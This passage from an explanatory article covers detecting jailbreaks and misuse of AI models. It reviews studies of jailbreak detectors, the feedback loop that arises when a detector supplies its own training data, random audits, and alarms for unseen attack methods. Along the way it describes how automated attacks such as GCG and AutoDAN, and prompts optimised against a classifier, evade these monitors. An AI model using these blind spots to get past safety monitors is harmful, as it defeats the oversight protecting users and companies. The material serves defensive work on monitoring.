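The 3,000 prompts from JailbreakChat came from only 76 texts, so each text appeared about 40 times. The researchers put a different harmful request in each copy so that the detector couldn't memorise the requests, but the rest of the text stayed the same. Once the detector had flagged the first few copies of a new text, they went into the next week's training set, which made later copies easy to recognise. Piet and colleagues don't separate this effect from slow change in the attacks. The repetition probably accounts for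 much of the 99.7%, which would then partly measure how well the detector recognises texts it has already been trained on. A test that kept every copy of some texts out of training would show how large the effect is.

The data also comes from 2023, when many jailbreaks were long role-playing scripts that people copied from one another. The study covers only single messages and assumes that attackers aren't trying to get past the detector. In 2026, an actor running an AI agent could use a model to rewrite his prompts and change his wording far faster.

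Piet and colleagues also tested two automated attack methods, GCG and AutoDAN, that were not in their data. Among the prompts that got a harmful reply, the detector retrained weekly caught 14% of the GCG attacks and 10% of the AutoDAN ones.

A second detector did much better because it ignores wording and tests what a prompt does. It examines only prompts whose replies a separate moderation tool flagged as harmful. A language model separates the disguise from the harmful request, and the system puts ten other harmful requests into the same disguise. If the replies cover at least five kinds of harm, the disguise counts as a general jailbreak. This detector caught 79% of the GCG attacks and 51% of the AutoDAN attacks.

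On the main dataset, the monitor caught 95.9% of the jailbreaks that drew a harmful reply, at a false-positive rate of 1%. The retrained detector did better, but the monitor's performance didn't change over the ten months. The monitor also caught 75% of the successful jailbreaks that the retrained detector missed. The researchers suggest that human analysts use the monitor to find new kinds of attack, since its false-positive rate may be too high for automatic retraining.

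The method doesn't transfer directly to data theft. A jailbreak uses a disguise that also works for other requests, whereas Actor A's request to copy the records is itself the abuse. The nearest equivalent is to look at what the coding agent did, such as whether it copied a database from a network it had just broken into.

### A detector that supplies its own training data

Any retraining can involve a milder form of self-labelling, because a company trains on the abuse it has found, and it may have found much of that abuse with the current detector.

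Suppose that in one month data thieves have 200 conversations, half using A's script and half in Actor B's style. The detector flags 90 of the first group and 20 of the second. B's style makes up half of the abuse but only 18% of the flagged abuse, so a training set built from flags underrepresents it, and the next detector will probably be worse at recognising it.

The 80 conversations that the detector missed can do more harm if engineers draw their harmless examples from unflagged traffic, because those 80 may go into the training set labelled as harmless. A new classifier that copies the old one's decisions exactly will flag the same 20. If it can't tell the two groups apart, it will score all 100 near 20%, because only about 20% of the conversations like B's in its training data are labelled as abuse. With a threshold of 25%, it will flag none of them, and the following month's data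 will contain no examples of B's manner labelled as abuse.

The usual statistics won't show this. Reviewers will confirm a high share of the flags, and measured recall will stay high because nobody has labelled the missed conversations as abusive. Piet and colleagues avoided a similar problem when they designed their monitor. They considered using the detector's output to choose which prompts to examine, but rejected the idea because it would have left out whatever the detector had missed. A company therefore needs examples that it gets without using the detector.

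### Random audits and outside reports

The most direct remedy is to examine a random sample of all conversations, flagged or not, but the sample has to be very large. If one conversation in 100,000 is abusive, a random million contains about 10 abusive ones, and chance alone could make that number vary from 4 to 17. At a minute per conversation, one person would need more than eight years of full-time work to read the whole sample.

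A model that reads the written policy can do the first pass. It should work differently from the classifier, or it will tend to miss the same abuse. If it wrongly selects 0.1% of the harmless conversations, people will have about 1,000 of them to read. If it recognises 80% of abuse, the audit will find about eight of the ten abusive conversations.

An audit that finds no missed abuse is only weak evidence that the classifier misses very little. If a company finds no abuse in a million unflagged conversations, it could still be missing up to three in every million, or about 30 a day on a platform with 10 million daily conversations. A monthly audit is therefore better for finding new kinds of abuse than for measuring recall precisely.

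Engineers can find missed abuse by reviewing fewer conversations if they sample those that scored just below the threshold. Suppose a detector on the larger platform misses 40 abusive conversations a day, and 20 of these are in the top-scoring 1% of unflagged traffic, which is about 100,000 conversations. A random sample of 50,000 from that 1% would contain about ten of them. But this method will miss any abuse that the detector scores very low, so the company also needs some purely random sampling.

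Outside reports don't depend on the detector, so they also show how much it misses. If it had already flagged 8 of the last 20 actors reported this way, its recall on actors of this kind is around 40%, though with so few cases the true figure could be between about 20% and 60%. Outside reports over-represent abuse that leaves victims or public traces, so they are little help in estimating recall on, for example, weapons research.

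Signals that don't depend on wording, such as payment details or network addresses shared with a banned account, can also lead to conversations that the detector missed. These conversations are especially useful for training because the detector didn't select them. Annotators still have to judge each one by what the user was trying to do, because some linked accounts may have been used only for ordinary work.

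The provenance records should also show how the company found each training example. If 95% of a new training set came from the detector's own flags, engineers can look for more examples from other sources, or give the other 5% more weight, before they retrain.

### Alarms for attacks from an unknown source

Audits and outside reports can take weeks to reveal a new kind of abuse. Two 2026 studies tested automatic alarms that might detect it sooner.

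Qian, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Unseen Jailbreak Sources*, start with a stream of attack prompts and ask whether any known attack method could have produced it. Their detector, Persist-3, reads the internal activations of the model under attack and works in five steps:

1. For each known method, it measures how far the new prompt lies from that method's typical prompts, and finds what share of the method's reference prompts lie at least as far away. A share of 1% means that the prompt would be very unusual for that method.
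2. It takes the negative natural logarithm of the share, so 1% becomes 4.6. A prompt that really does come from the method scores about 1 on average.
3. It averages these scores over the latest ten prompts, separately for each method.
4. It keeps the lowest average, which belongs to the method that best explains the ten prompts.
5. It raises an alarm if this lowest average stays above a threshold for three prompts in a row.

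An attacker who switches from one known method to another will rarely set off the alarm. In the tests, 0.6% of such streams did, most likely because ten prompts that straddle a switch may fit neither method.

The researchers left out each of eleven attack methods in turn and switched to the missing one halfway through a stream of 1,000 prompts. Persist-3 detected the switch in 45.8% of streams. A cumulative method, which adds up evidence over the whole stream instead of the last few prompts, detected it in 64.8%. Neither raised a false alarm in 1,835 streams that each came from a single known method. The cumulative method probably did better because weak evidence can build up over hundreds of prompts. When the researchers limited its memory to ten prompts, it detected only 37.7% of switches. However, an old attack method stops affecting Persist-3 after 12 new prompts, while it may keep affecting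 the cumulative method.

Unseen methods were harder to detect the more they resembled a known one. Across the eleven methods, the correlation between detection and distance from the nearest known method was 0.98.

Qian and colleagues also replayed recorded attacks against two existing guards. Once Persist-3 raised an alarm, the system escalated every later prompt in the stream for stricter review. Assuming escalation always prevents the harm, this raised the share of successful attacks intercepted from 39.7% to 47.1% with one guard and from 30.4% to 37.4% with the other.

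Persist-3 needs a stream of attacks as input. Harmless prompts would probably match none of the known attack methods either, so it could raise alarms constantly on ordinary traffic. A company could run it on one account's flagged conversations to alert reviewers when the account does something new, and send those conversations to annotators first. This wouldn't find abuse that the classifier never flags.

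An alarm based on the classifier's scores can run on all traffic. Leong (2026), in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, compared the latest 100 or 200 scores with a fixed reference set by measuring the largest gap between their cumulative distributions. The alarm detected the change without a false alarm in 86.8% of 800 simulated runs, which covered four classifiers and five kinds of change. With the 100-score window, detection took about 40 prompts on average. But the simulated traffic switched abruptly from harmless prompts to mostly harmful ones, and Leong points out that the results show how well the alarm detects an artificial change in the scores, not a loss in accuracy.

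In Leong's further tests, where only some of the traffic changed, the alarm reached a detection rate of 80% only when the new prompts made up at least 20% of traffic. A different statistic, which accumulates small deviations, reached the same rate at 4% in a simulation, after about 930 prompts. If one conversation in 100,000 is abusive, the abusive share is 4,000 times smaller than that 4%. The alarm could work on a much smaller group, such as the accounts that share one payment card, where a single actor may produce most of the conversations.

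Harmless traffic also set off the alarm more often when it was more varied. Including creative writing, code and longer conversations raised the false-alarm rate from 4.3% to 23.4%. Resetting the threshold on a representative sample brought it down to 2.6%. A company would have to repeat this reset whenever its customers change, though an alarm caused by a new group of customers can be useful, because the classifier's false-positive rate may have changed too.

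The alarm's most serious failure was on 22 prompts that Leong had optimised to get past one of the classifiers. The classifier scored most of them as safe, so its scores looked normal and the alarm missed them in 38 of 40 runs. The runs reused the same 22 prompts, so 38 of 40 isn't a reliable estimate of the failure rate. But an alarm that uses only the classifier's scores can't detect any abuse that the classifier scores like ordinary traffic. Actor B's first conversations, which scored 4%, would be an example.

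### Responding when the detector falls behind

A company should also decide in advance how long it will tolerate a known gap. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025), the paper behind AISI's advice on thresholds, describes a hypothetical developer that keeps testers attacking its safeguards after release. The testers may search the internet for new jailbreaks and buy them on the dark web, as a novice attacker could. A bug bounty, which pays outsiders who report weaknesses, could serve the same purpose. If the estimated risk rises too far, the developer has one month to improve its safeguards, and it may restrict access to the model if the risk stays high.

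A month is probably too long for data theft, since an actor like A could steal from several companies in that time. For abuse this quick, the company could take a few days instead, and meanwhile limit the risky feature, such as network access for the coding agent, to accounts with verified owners.
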